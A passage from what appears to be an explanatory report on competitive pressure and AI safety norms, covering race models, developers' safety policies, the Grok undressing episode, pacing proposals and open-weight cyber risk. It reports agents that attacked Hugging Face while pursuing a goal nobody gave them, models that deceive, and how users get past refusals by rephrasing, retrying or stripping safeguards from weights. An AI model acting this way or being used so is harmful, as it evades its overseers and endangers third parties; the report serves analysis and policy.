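careless: 2.5q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 0.5q

A developer does better by being careful if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to be careful. If it thought the likelihood was 60%, it would be careless, even though it would prefer both to be careful. An expected penalty of only 0.5 for carelessness would lower the threshold to one-third.

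A law that covers only one developer also works much better in this game. If a penalty above 1 applies only to A, A will be careful, and B will do best by being careful too. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same law would just have helped B. People who disagree about racing in AI are therefore often disagreeing about a factual question, whether a company gains by being the only one to cut safety.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all gave OpenAI as their affiliation, analysed AI safety as a problem of this kind in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They named five conditions that help companies cooperate, each of which corresponds to a number in the game. The examples in the table are illustrations.

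| Condition | Change in the game | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | q rises | Outsiders confirm that a rival runs its tests |
| Shared upside | The 3 rises | People use AI more because they trust the whole industry |
| Low exposure | The 1 rises | A short delay does not lose customers for good |
| Low advantage | The 4 falls | Courts make a careless developer pay for harm |
| Shared downside | The 2 falls | A disaster at one company brings harsh rules for all |

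Their analysis assumes that being first is at least moderately valuable, that several companies are close together, and that companies care only about profit. They consider the last assumption implausible but use it as a worst case, since most other motives favour caution. They also acknowledge that latecomers often do better than pioneers, because they can copy the pioneers' research and learn from their mistakes. Cursor, for example, built Composer 2 on a model that Moonshot had paid to train. Developers have less reason to hurry when coming second is cheap and profitable.

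### Why the number of developers matters

A shared norm is harder to maintain when more developers have to follow it. If each of n developers follows it with probability 0.95, independently of the others, the chance that all of them do is 0.95ⁿ.

| Developers | Chance that all keep the norm | Expected number that break it |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.74 | 0.3 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.006 | 5 |

Six companies signed the White House accord of September 2026, and twenty signed the Seoul commitments. If six developers each had a 95% chance of complying, independently of the others, then 100 developers would each need a 99.7% chance for full compliance to be equally likely.

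Developers watch one another, so the table's assumption that they act independently is unrealistic. If they tend to keep or break a norm together, full compliance is more likely than the table suggests, but breaches will come in groups. The effect of a few breaches also depends on the norm. The public gets most of the benefit of labeling AI-generated images if 95 of 100 developers do it, but if 95 of 100 refuse to help people make biological weapons, an attacker can use one of the other five.

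### A model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which n teams try to be the first to build a very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise succeeds.

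A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Another number, µ, measures how much skill matters. A weak team can overtake a strong one by dropping its precautions if µ is small, but usually can't if µ is large.

In the simplest version no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it, so it gains εse/µ. However, in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, a disaster is now more likely by ε, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

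se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en)

If the formula gives a number above 1, the teams choose complete safety. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 1, their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
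| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In these examples, more enmity and more teams both raise the risk, except that extra teams can reduce it when teams know only their own capability and µ is high. In that case, only weak teams cut corners on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

More surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know how capable they and their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks. When all teams' capabilities are known to everyone, the leading team sets its safety level according to its lead over the second team. With a lead of Δ, it chooses s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, so it chooses complete safety when it is far ahead but not when the two are close.

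In the model, the dangerous knowledge is about capability. In the stag hunt, a developer also needs to know whether its rivals are careful, and evidence that they are can reduce the pressure to race. A company's safety report often contains both kinds of information, so the model's result doesn't necessarily count against laws that make developers publish more.

The model assumes a single finish line and one possible disaster, and it treats safety only as something that slows developers down. Real developers release new models every few months, and they can lose customers or face lawsuits between releases. Careful testing can also make a product better. The model still gives reasons to expect more corner-cutting when there are many close and hostile competitors, but these simplifications mean its percentages are not forecasts.

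### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Some companies' safety policies take their rivals' behaviour into account. In an April 2025 update to its safety framework, OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It set four conditions for doing so: OpenAI would confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards at a "more protective" level. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism at the time.

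OpenAI's reasoning depends on marginal risk, the extra danger that one more model adds. If a rival already sells an unprotected model that can help with cyberattacks, an attacker can use that one, and OpenAI's safeguards may prevent little. This reasoning is sensible for a single decision but risky as a general policy, because if every developer had such a clause, the least careful one could lead all the others to weaken their safeguards. A second unprotected model also adds some danger, since it would still be available if the authorities shut down the first.

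A clause like this could in principle encourage care by acting as a threat. Suppose the two developers in the prisoner's dilemma play again with every new model, and each will be careful until the other is careless, then careless from then on. A developer that breaks the pattern gets 4 instead of 3 once, then 2 instead of 3 for every later model. If δ is the weight it gives to each release compared with the one before, staying careful pays when

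3/(1 − δ) ≥ 4 + 2δ/(1 − δ), which means δ ≥ 1/2

The threat fails if a company thinks the next model will decide the race, because the company then gives almost no weight to later releases. That belief can be dangerous even if no single model will decide the race.

Other developers also say their safety measures depend on one another. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) quotes Google DeepMind's view that its framework will effectively protect society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection. Anthropic calls safety "a collective action problem". These statements are weaker than OpenAI's clause, because a company can recognise that it depends on others without reserving the right to copy them.

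OpenAI's conduct since then does not fit the simplest theory of a race to the bottom. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before the company releases a model with "High" capabilities. If a model reaches the "Critical" level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified suitable safeguards and security controls. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity and needed stronger safeguards.

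*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring has a compute overhead of about 20%. If that applied to all use of a model, OpenAI would need six chips for work that a rival without monitoring could do with five. OpenAI accepted this overhead only after a public failure, while it was rewriting its framework. Its announcement about Astra still linked to the framework's April 2025 update, which contains the clause about rivals.

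### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, its safety framework, required the company to put specified protections in place or pause if a model reached a certain level of ability, regardless of what its rivals did. Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0, released in February 2026. Gallagher reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *TIME* that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

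According to *TIME*, the new policy promised to match or exceed competitors' safety efforts. It also promised to delay development if Anthropic's leaders thought both that the company was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. If they thought the company was in second place, even a significant risk of catastrophe would not trigger the promised delay.

Anthropic argued that if careful developers stop and others continue, the least careful will set the pace. The race model partly supports this, since a team with a large lead can take more safety precautions than one with a rival close behind. But the new condition is hard to enforce, because outsiders can't determine whether a company's leaders believe they are ahead as easily as they can compare a test result with a published threshold.

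Version 3.0 removed the promise to pause. Anterola and colleagues found that it also had no cyber category, although Anthropic continued to test for dangerous cyber abilities. The previous version had described these abilities but left the threshold for them undecided.

Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted something similar in July 2024. According to Gallagher's summary, they argued that companies need investors and suppliers of computing power to pay for training runs costing billions of dollars, and that these backers will not accept promises that reduce their returns, so even a developer mainly motivated by safety at the start comes under pressure to maximise profit. Anthropic's revision fits this prediction, but one case is not enough to tell how much of the pressure came from investors and how much from the company's own belief that it had to stay near the front.

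### Grok and the market for fewer restrictions

Companies can also market a lack of restrictions as a feature. When xAI launched Grok in November 2023, it promised the chatbot would answer "spicy questions" that most other AI systems rejected. In August 2025 it added a "spicy" setting to its image and video generator that allowed partial nudity.

Demand for fewer restrictions can be healthy. A chatbot that refuses ordinary questions about medicine or history is a worse product, and competition gives its developer a reason to fix it. But marketing a chatbot as less restricted can also attract people who want help harming someone else.

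At the end of December 2025, many users of X, the social network that xAI owned, began asking the chatbot Grok to undress people in photographs that others had posted. X had recently begun letting users edit any posted picture with Grok. Grok often complied and published the results on X, including some images of children.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had previously sued, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group counted photorealistic sexualised images in general, so its total does not measure how many depicted a real person who had not agreed.

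Governments reacted within days, mostly under laws that do not mention frontier AI:

| Date in January 2026 | Authority | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 10–11 | Indonesia and Malaysia | Temporarily blocked Grok |
| 12 | Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator | Opened an investigation of X under the Online Safety Act |
| 14 | California's Attorney General | Opened an investigation of xAI, then demanded two days later that it stop |
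| 26 | European Commission | Opened an investigation of X and Grok under the Digital Services Act |

On 9 January the company limited Grok's image generation on X to paying subscribers. The British government objected that this turned the creation of unlawful images into a premium service. On 14 January X announced that Grok's account on the site would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. It also promised to block the generation of such images in places where they were illegal. Reuters reporters who tested Grok after these changes still obtained sexualised images, in some cases after telling it that the people shown had not consented.

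It is hard to say how much xAI gained from imposing fewer restrictions, because Grok also benefited from being part of a large social network. But the episode shows how a developer's gain from being less careful than its competitors can shrink. The harm was visible on a public website, victims could recognise themselves, and several governments already had relevant laws. xAI reversed part of its policy in about two weeks, before any of these investigations had led to a fine.

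xAI faced much less pressure over Grok Code Fast 1, the coding model it released despite a dishonesty score above the company's own limit, where nobody could identify a victim. Gallagher notes that a later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49% on the same test, just under the 50% limit. The limit may have influenced xAI, or the score may have been a coincidence.

### Customers, lawsuits and employees

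Companies that buy AI often have strong reasons to prefer a careful supplier. A bank that uses a chatbot to advise its customers will have to answer for bad advice, and a hospital can't easily use a model that leaks patient records. Askell and colleagues explain that this market pressure can produce safe products if developers know how safe their products are, buyers can find out too, and buyers act on what they learn. A developer that wants to keep its customers for years also has to protect its reputation.

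AI meets these conditions only partly. Buyers can't predict how a neural network will behave by inspecting it. If they can't tell a safe model from a dangerous one, they won't pay more for the safe one. Many of the people at risk are also not customers. Askell and colleagues compare this with a car whose faulty brakes endanger pedestrians as well as the driver. Hugging Face was in a similar position when OpenAI's agents attacked it, because the danger came from an experiment rather than a product it had chosen to use. Market pressure therefore works better against a chatbot that embarrasses the bank using it than against one that helps somebody attack a third party.

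Lawsuits can fill part of that gap because victims can sue even if they bought nothing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks AI companies should be responsible for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI legislation (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Amodei and Mowshowitz agree that liability is necessary but not enough, partly because a company cannot pay more than it has. If a company worth $1 trillion caused $5 trillion in damage, it could pay for at most a fifth of it, so the threat of a lawsuit would not fully reflect the risk.

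Developers also compete for skilled staff. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking recruits who joined Anthropic because of a safety practice to give that reason to the companies they had turned down. After a few recruits had done this, Amodei writes, those companies almost always became much more interested in the practice. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top", in which a leading company shows that responsible practices are possible and competition for employees and customers leads others to copy them.

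Mowshowitz likes this mechanism but sees two problems with it. Candidates who want a job at Anthropic may say they care about its safety practices because they think the company wants to hear it, which could mislead other companies. More seriously, Anthropic has to build highly capable models to have this influence, which encourages others to build them faster. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", so the tradeoff looks bad. Amodei acknowledges the tension and accepts that a company can exert some of this influence without being in the lead.

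Recent events give the idea some support. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to that of employees. On 16 November OpenAI announced a similar scheme with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Anthropic's example may have contributed to OpenAI's decision, but OpenAI had also signed the White House accord, which promised outside auditors, and was under investigation over the attack on Hugging Face. Moonshot, which had signed neither the Seoul commitments nor the accord, removed cyberattack material from its newest model's training data, giving up some of the model's hacking ability.

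### Amodei's case for a shared pace

On 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers slow down together, and gave two reasons for a change of mind. Since about the summer, AI had been advancing much faster because models were increasingly helping to build their successors. The attack on Hugging Face had also shown that large groups of agents could pursue a goal nobody had given them. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over much of the internet's computers, causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

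Pacing, as Amodei defines it, means that companies take enough time to make their models safe and outside evaluators confirm that they have done so. Training does not have to stop. Amodei thought the pause some people proposed in 2023 made little sense because researchers could learn little about the risks from the weaker models of that time. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study these problems directly. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

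The plan has three steps:

- Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators continuing access to its staff, training methods and models. Anthropic committed to this step alone.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes agreement difficult.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, with ways to check that everyone complies.

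In the two-developer game, evaluators would raise trust by letting each company know what its rivals were doing. Binding limits would reduce what a company gains by being the only careless one. International agreements would cover rivals that the rules would otherwise miss. This order makes sense because companies can invite evaluators immediately, but evaluators alone do not make carelessness less profitable. If the game is a prisoner's dilemma, a company that knows for certain its rival is careful still does better by cutting corners.

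Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed the proposal's general direction within nine hours. However, they committed to little and did not define "slow". David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, Sacks wrote, the proposal would look like an attempt to shape regulation in their own favour.

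That challenge is a fair test of sincerity, but a company could fail it and still be sincere. In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer that wants both sides to be careful still loses by being careful alone, so it can support a rule for everyone while refusing to follow it alone. But a company hoping to weaken its competitors could make the same argument.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Karpf points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public. A shared slowdown could protect its lead, even if its concern about the risks was genuine. This is a good reason for governments to set the limits and for people outside the companies to check them. It is a weaker argument against slowing down, because a policy that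 benefits Anthropic can also reduce the danger to everyone else.

American antitrust law is another obstacle because it restricts agreements between competitors. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that the fear of an investigation may deter companies from joint testing or sharing information, even when cooperation would clearly help. The legal risk of a pause depends on how companies arrange it. An article in Lawfare discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses and notifies the others, which pause work on similar models until they have dealt with the danger. A binding promise to pause together carries more legal risk than letting each company decide for itself, which raises little concern because the main American antitrust provision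 applies only to agreements.

The legally safest pause is therefore also the one that competition is most likely to undermine. A government could remove this conflict by ordering every developer to follow the same limit, since companies would then be obeying a law instead of making a private deal. It could decide when the limit applied by using common thresholds like those Anterola and colleagues are trying to develop.

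In November Amodei said such a law might include risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a wider limit on the pace of development.

Developers outside the law's reach would still limit how strict it could be. Amodei acknowledges that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies are ahead of China. If the lead were six months, a nine-month delay would leave American companies three months behind. Amodei wants the United States to protect its lead through export controls on technology while seeking an agreement with China. Sacks and other critics doubt that China would slow down, and Berkowitz found no similar change of view among Chinese developers.

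## Can safety norms hold once model weights are public?

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer see who uses the model, stop people from removing its safeguards or take the copies back. Norms for open-weight models therefore have to apply mostly before release, when the developer can still decide what to train into the model and whether to release it. More is at stake as open models improve. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by only four to seven months in hacking ability.

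### What a developer loses on release

A company with a closed model handles every request on machines it controls. It can run classifiers, programs that flag dangerous requests, and ban the people who send them. If somebody finds a way around a safeguard, the company can fix the safeguard for all users at once, or withdraw the model if nothing else works. AISI explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that developers permanently lose these options when they publish the weights, because anyone can copy the model and run it on a private computer.

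Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, remains in the published model. But it consists of changes to the weights, so anyone who can alter the weights can often undo it easily.

Laws that rely on the developer's knowledge also become weaker. SB 53, for example, requires a developer to report a critical safety incident only after discovering it. A developer that runs its own model might discover an incident in its records, but it may never find out if the model is running on thousands of other people's computers.

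### How often people get past safeguards

Users can sometimes get past a model's refusals just by changing how they ask. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) tested this on GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu. In simulated attacks, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but failed against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Zhipu, published the results, but AISI had a similar experience with other open models. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, AISI's testers got past the refusals by trying a few more times.

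People can also alter the weights so that a model stops refusing requests, and share the result. The AI security company 10a Labs, in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), found 3,471 such models on Hugging Face from January 2024 to early March 2026, along with 8,164 compressed copies, which are easier to run on ordinary computers. Producers published about 89 altered models a month until late 2025, when a new tool automated most of the work, and about 338 a month after that.

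Altered models often comply with unsafe requests, as their makers intend. 10a Labs cites a 2025 study by Sokhansanj of 8,608 such models, which complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests. An attacker can get a higher rate than this average by choosing the most compliant model.

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) counted 11,598 altered models among more than 700,000 on Hugging Face. The altered models averaged 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in total. The number of people who downloaded them must be much smaller, since one person can download many models and automated systems add to the count. Hugging Face had flagged only 16.5% of the altered models as not suitable for all audiences.

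The two counts differ partly because the researchers searched in different ways. 10a Labs classified its results with an AI model and did not check the model's accuracy against human judgements, so its totals are approximate.

Many people want an altered model for harmless reasons, such as writing fiction that the original refuses to write. 10a Labs examined 1,643 public software projects that used or recommended altered models and classified 25% as explicitly malicious. The rest could serve both legitimate and harmful purposes.

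Deleting an altered model often has little effect because other people have already copied it. One account that published 936 compressed copies disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs collected the data, but copies of its work remained available elsewhere. Three accounts made 52% of all the compressed copies, so hosting sites might achieve more by acting against major redistributors than against the original producers of the altered models.

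### How AISI measured the gap

For each of two leading open models, AISI looked for an earlier closed model with similar results and counted the months between their releases.

The evaluation used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. Each model had five attempts per task. The second was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network with about 20 computers, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model tried it ten times.

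| Test | Open model | Comparable closed model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| Short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| Simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

In AISI's tests of open models released from January to September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. The short tasks give the stronger evidence, because AISI had few simulated networks. However, only eight of the 70 tasks were at expert level, so the comparison is probably less reliable for the most advanced attacks. The simulated network also had no defenders. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did not adapt its methods to them.

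The estimate applies only to hacking, and it was made before open models had time to match the large advances of two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, in April 2026. Barry later compared models on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The best open model by then, GLM-5.3, scored as high as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. This gap is slightly longer than the earlier estimate, but the two methods differ, so it does not show that open models have fallen further behind.

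### What a short gap means for norms on closed models

Suppose every closed developer obeys a norm that requires them to keep dangerous hacking abilities away from untrustworthy users. If open models follow at the pace AISI measured, attackers can get the same abilities without safeguards four to seven months later. The norm therefore keeps only the last few months of advances out of attackers' hands. That protection is still worth having because the newest abilities are the most dangerous.

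The value of a delay depends on how defenders use the time. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a limited group of defenders access to Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had similarly capable models. GLM-5.3, which can also build complete cyberattacks on its own, arrived about five months after Mythos Preview. Finding a vulnerability made defenders safer from GLM-5.3 only where someone had also written a fix and users had installed it.

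A norm that slows only closed developers could shorten this head start. If it delayed them by three months and open developers kept their pace, the gap would fall from 4–7 months to 1–4 months. The effect would be smaller if open developers learn much of what they know from closed models, through distillation or published research, because they would then slow down too.

Closed developers' safeguards still have some value once an open model has caught up, because the largest open models need expensive hardware and many careless or unskilled attackers will use whatever is most convenient. But the marginal risk argument, which OpenAI's clause about its rivals relies on, gets stronger as the gap closes.

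### US government tests of Chinese models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, has assessed several Chinese open models. In its tests, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 50.5% on CVE-Bench, a test of exploiting known software flaws, compared with 36.7% for DeepSeek V3.1 and 65.6% for OpenAI's closed GPT-5. On Cybench, another hacking test, Kimi scored 40.0%, below the 49.5% of gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. A month after release, Kimi had less than 5% of the Hugging Face downloads that gpt-oss had at the same age.

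Its successor, Kimi K3, was much more capable. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports results on the same simulated network that AISI had used for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so six and seven times.

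The agencies also tested whether models could turn 41 known flaws in V8, part of the Chrome browser, into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, with partial credit for intermediate steps. Kimi never reached the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice on the target. The best American models reached it for about 20 flaws.

On ability alone, these results are reassuring for the United States. But the agencies switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, and the public gets versions with the safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. Someone without special access may therefore find a model that completes half of an attack more useful than a stronger model that refuses to attempt it.

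In September CAISI assessed GLM-5.3 and, according to Fasano and colleagues, called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

Moonshot made Kimi K3 available through its own service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The agencies released their first results on 23 July, when Moonshot could still have withheld the weights, but it went ahead with the open release. A norm could require a gap like this, with enough time for outsiders to test a model before its release becomes irreversible. Eleven days is very short for such testing. The agencies ran only a selection of tests, and their estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability rested on the V8 test alone.

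### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot changed its approach with the next version. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced on 23 October 2026, is Kimi K3 with much more post-training. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that the company noticed the model's hacking ability rising steadily during this training. Moonshot traced the rise to security-related material in the general data for mid-training (a stage between pre-training and post-training) and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Before the open release, it removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

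Moonshot then measured the effect with its own test, which uses recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to run code of its choice on the target. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives Moonshot's score for a rival open model from DeepSeek.

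| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the extra training had raised the score by 57.2 points, and the removal reversed only 9.5 points of that gain, about a sixth. Anyone who downloads the new model still gets a far better hacking tool than Kimi K3.

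Moonshot said it wanted to avoid extending the limits of what AI can do in cyberattacks with an open model, not to make the model harmless. It said that Kimi K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. The removal also put it below DeepSeek's model, which it would otherwise have passed. On this measure, attackers therefore gained little from the release, since a slightly better open model already existed. But the limit set by Moonshot's rule rises whenever closed models improve, so people could still download more dangerous models each year even if every open developer followed it.

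These percentages also depend heavily on the test. Kimi K3 solved a third of Moonshot's tasks but never managed to run its own code in the two governments' V8 test, so a score of 81% does not mean the model can break into 81% of real systems. Maier points out that outsiders could not check the comparison with closed models because Moonshot used an internal test. Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 4 November, which would let anyone test the released version, but measuring the effect of the removal would also require the version trained without it.

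Even so, few developers publish a comparison like this one. A safety norm could require it, because a developer that only announces it has removed dangerous material doesn't show how much difference the removal made.

### Whether removed abilities stay removed

Moonshot's 81% figure applies to the model before anyone has tried to restore the missing skills. Someone modifying the model could train it on security material again, using methods similar to Moonshot's own. Kimi K3.1 Pro also keeps whatever it learned in Kimi K3's original pre-training. Hacking relies heavily on ordinary programming skill, which is probably why the removal had a limited effect and why someone retraining the model would have a strong base to build on.

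Filtering harmful topics out of pre-training data may work better. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in an update on technical safeguards, cites evidence that this prevents misuse of open models more robustly. If a model never learned something, anyone modifying it has to supply that knowledge rather than uncover it. Filtering should be easier for specialised facts, such as how to handle a particular pathogen, than for skills that overlap with everyday coding. The report's overall judgement is that methods for reducing the risks of open models remain immature.

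Before releasing a model's weights, a developer can also modify the model as an attacker would. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes OpenAI doing this with gpt-oss in August 2025. The company trained the model to be as capable as possible at tasks related to biological threats, with access to web browsing, and at hacking contests. The modified model still performed worse than OpenAI o3, a closed model that was below the "High" level for biological risk in the company's framework.

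This kind of test measures how dangerous a skilled modifier could make the model, which is the right thing to measure for an open release. The result is still only an estimate, because modifiers can work on published weights for years and use techniques that did not exist when the developer ran the test.

### Who is responsible under EU rules

The EU's AI Act exempts providers of open models from its documentation duties, but not from its duties on copyright and training data. To qualify, a provider must publish the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use, and must license the model so that anyone can use, change and share it. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model does not qualify if the provider charges for it or licenses it only for research or non-commercial use.

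The EU AI Act's exemption for open-source models does not apply to models with systemic risk, so their providers have the Act's stricter duties whether or not the weights are public. If the Commission ordered a provider to withdraw an open model from the European market, the main effect would be to remove the official download page, and existing copies would keep working.

A downstream modifier can also become a provider. The Commission's guidelines suggest treating it as one if the modification used more than a third of the compute that went into the original model. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is a third of the Act's own threshold. A modifier that becomes a provider is responsible only for its changes, so it has to document the additional training but not the whole model.

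The formula C = 6ND shows who would meet this test. The model in the earlier example has 32 billion active parameters and took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, a third of which is 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Modification | Compute (FLOP) | Share of original | New provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 10 million tokens | 1.9 × 10¹⁸ | Less than a millionth | No |
| Fine-tuning on 1 trillion tokens | 1.9 × 10²³ | About 6% | No |
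| Training with three times the original compute | 9 × 10²⁴ | 300% | Yes |

The last row has the same proportions as Composer 2, if Cursor's figure for the base model is right. A company that changes a model this much and sells it in Europe should count as its provider. But removing a model's safeguards takes little training, and would stay hundreds of thousands of times below the limit. The test measures the amount of training, which is a poor guide to how dangerous the change was.

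Such a modifier can still break other laws, for example by helping a criminal or selling an illegal service. The original developer may also have duties, because the provider of a model with systemic risk must consider how people could misuse it. If an open model was trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP and the Commission has not designated it as posing systemic risk, the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models may leave nobody responsible for keeping the safeguards in place.

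### The case for open weights

Open models have considerable benefits. AISI's own Model Transparency team does safety research that requires access to weights. Companies and hospitals can run an open model on their own computers without sending data to its developer. They can also adapt it to a particular task, and the developer cannot change or discontinue the version they use.

Open models can also be much cheaper, for attackers as well as legitimate users. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI calculated a cost of $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, based on the developers' advertised prices.

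Without open models, customers would depend on very few suppliers. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026) states that three providers account for about 88% of American companies' use of AI through APIs. Its writer works for Reflection, which develops open models. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that open systems are not inherently less secure, and that American rules against them would favour domestic developers of closed models and let other countries lead in open ones.

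Supporters of open weights often compare them with open-source software, whose code anyone can inspect and improve. The July 2026 industry letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* points out that such software now supports most of the internet. The comparison is only partly convincing, because programmers can find flaws by reading source code, whereas nobody can yet read a model's weights in the same way. Software users also have a reason to install updates that fix flaws, but someone who has deliberately removed a model's safeguards has no reason to install better ones.

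Security specialists disagree about whether wide access helps attackers or defenders more. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that defenders have the advantage of greater numbers, more computing power, and the ability to check software before releasing it. Saxe wants powerful closed models to be widely available, with monitoring, and wants American companies to release open models more aggressively. But Saxe also expects attackers to avoid closed models, where companies can catch them, and notes that people can alter open models to make them even more useful for attacks. If that is right, open release gives attackers models they can alter and use with less risk of being caught, and whether attackers or defenders benefit more depends on how quickly defenders find and fix flaws in their own software.

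### The case for limits

The main argument for limiting open releases is that a developer cannot reverse a mistake. If a closed model turns out to be more dangerous than it appeared in testing, the company can restrict it the same day, but an open model remains available as long as anyone keeps a copy. This is a reason to require stronger evidence of safety before an open release, even if the average open model does more good than harm.

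How much harm to expect is uncertain. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisits an earlier claim that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview had become public in April. The claim rested partly on GLM-5.3, which reached a similar level and caused no obvious disaster in its first month. By the end of October, researchers had disclosed a wave of critical software flaws and reports of hacking had increased. Lambert still largely defends the claim but is nervous about it, and concedes that "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive and turbulent period.

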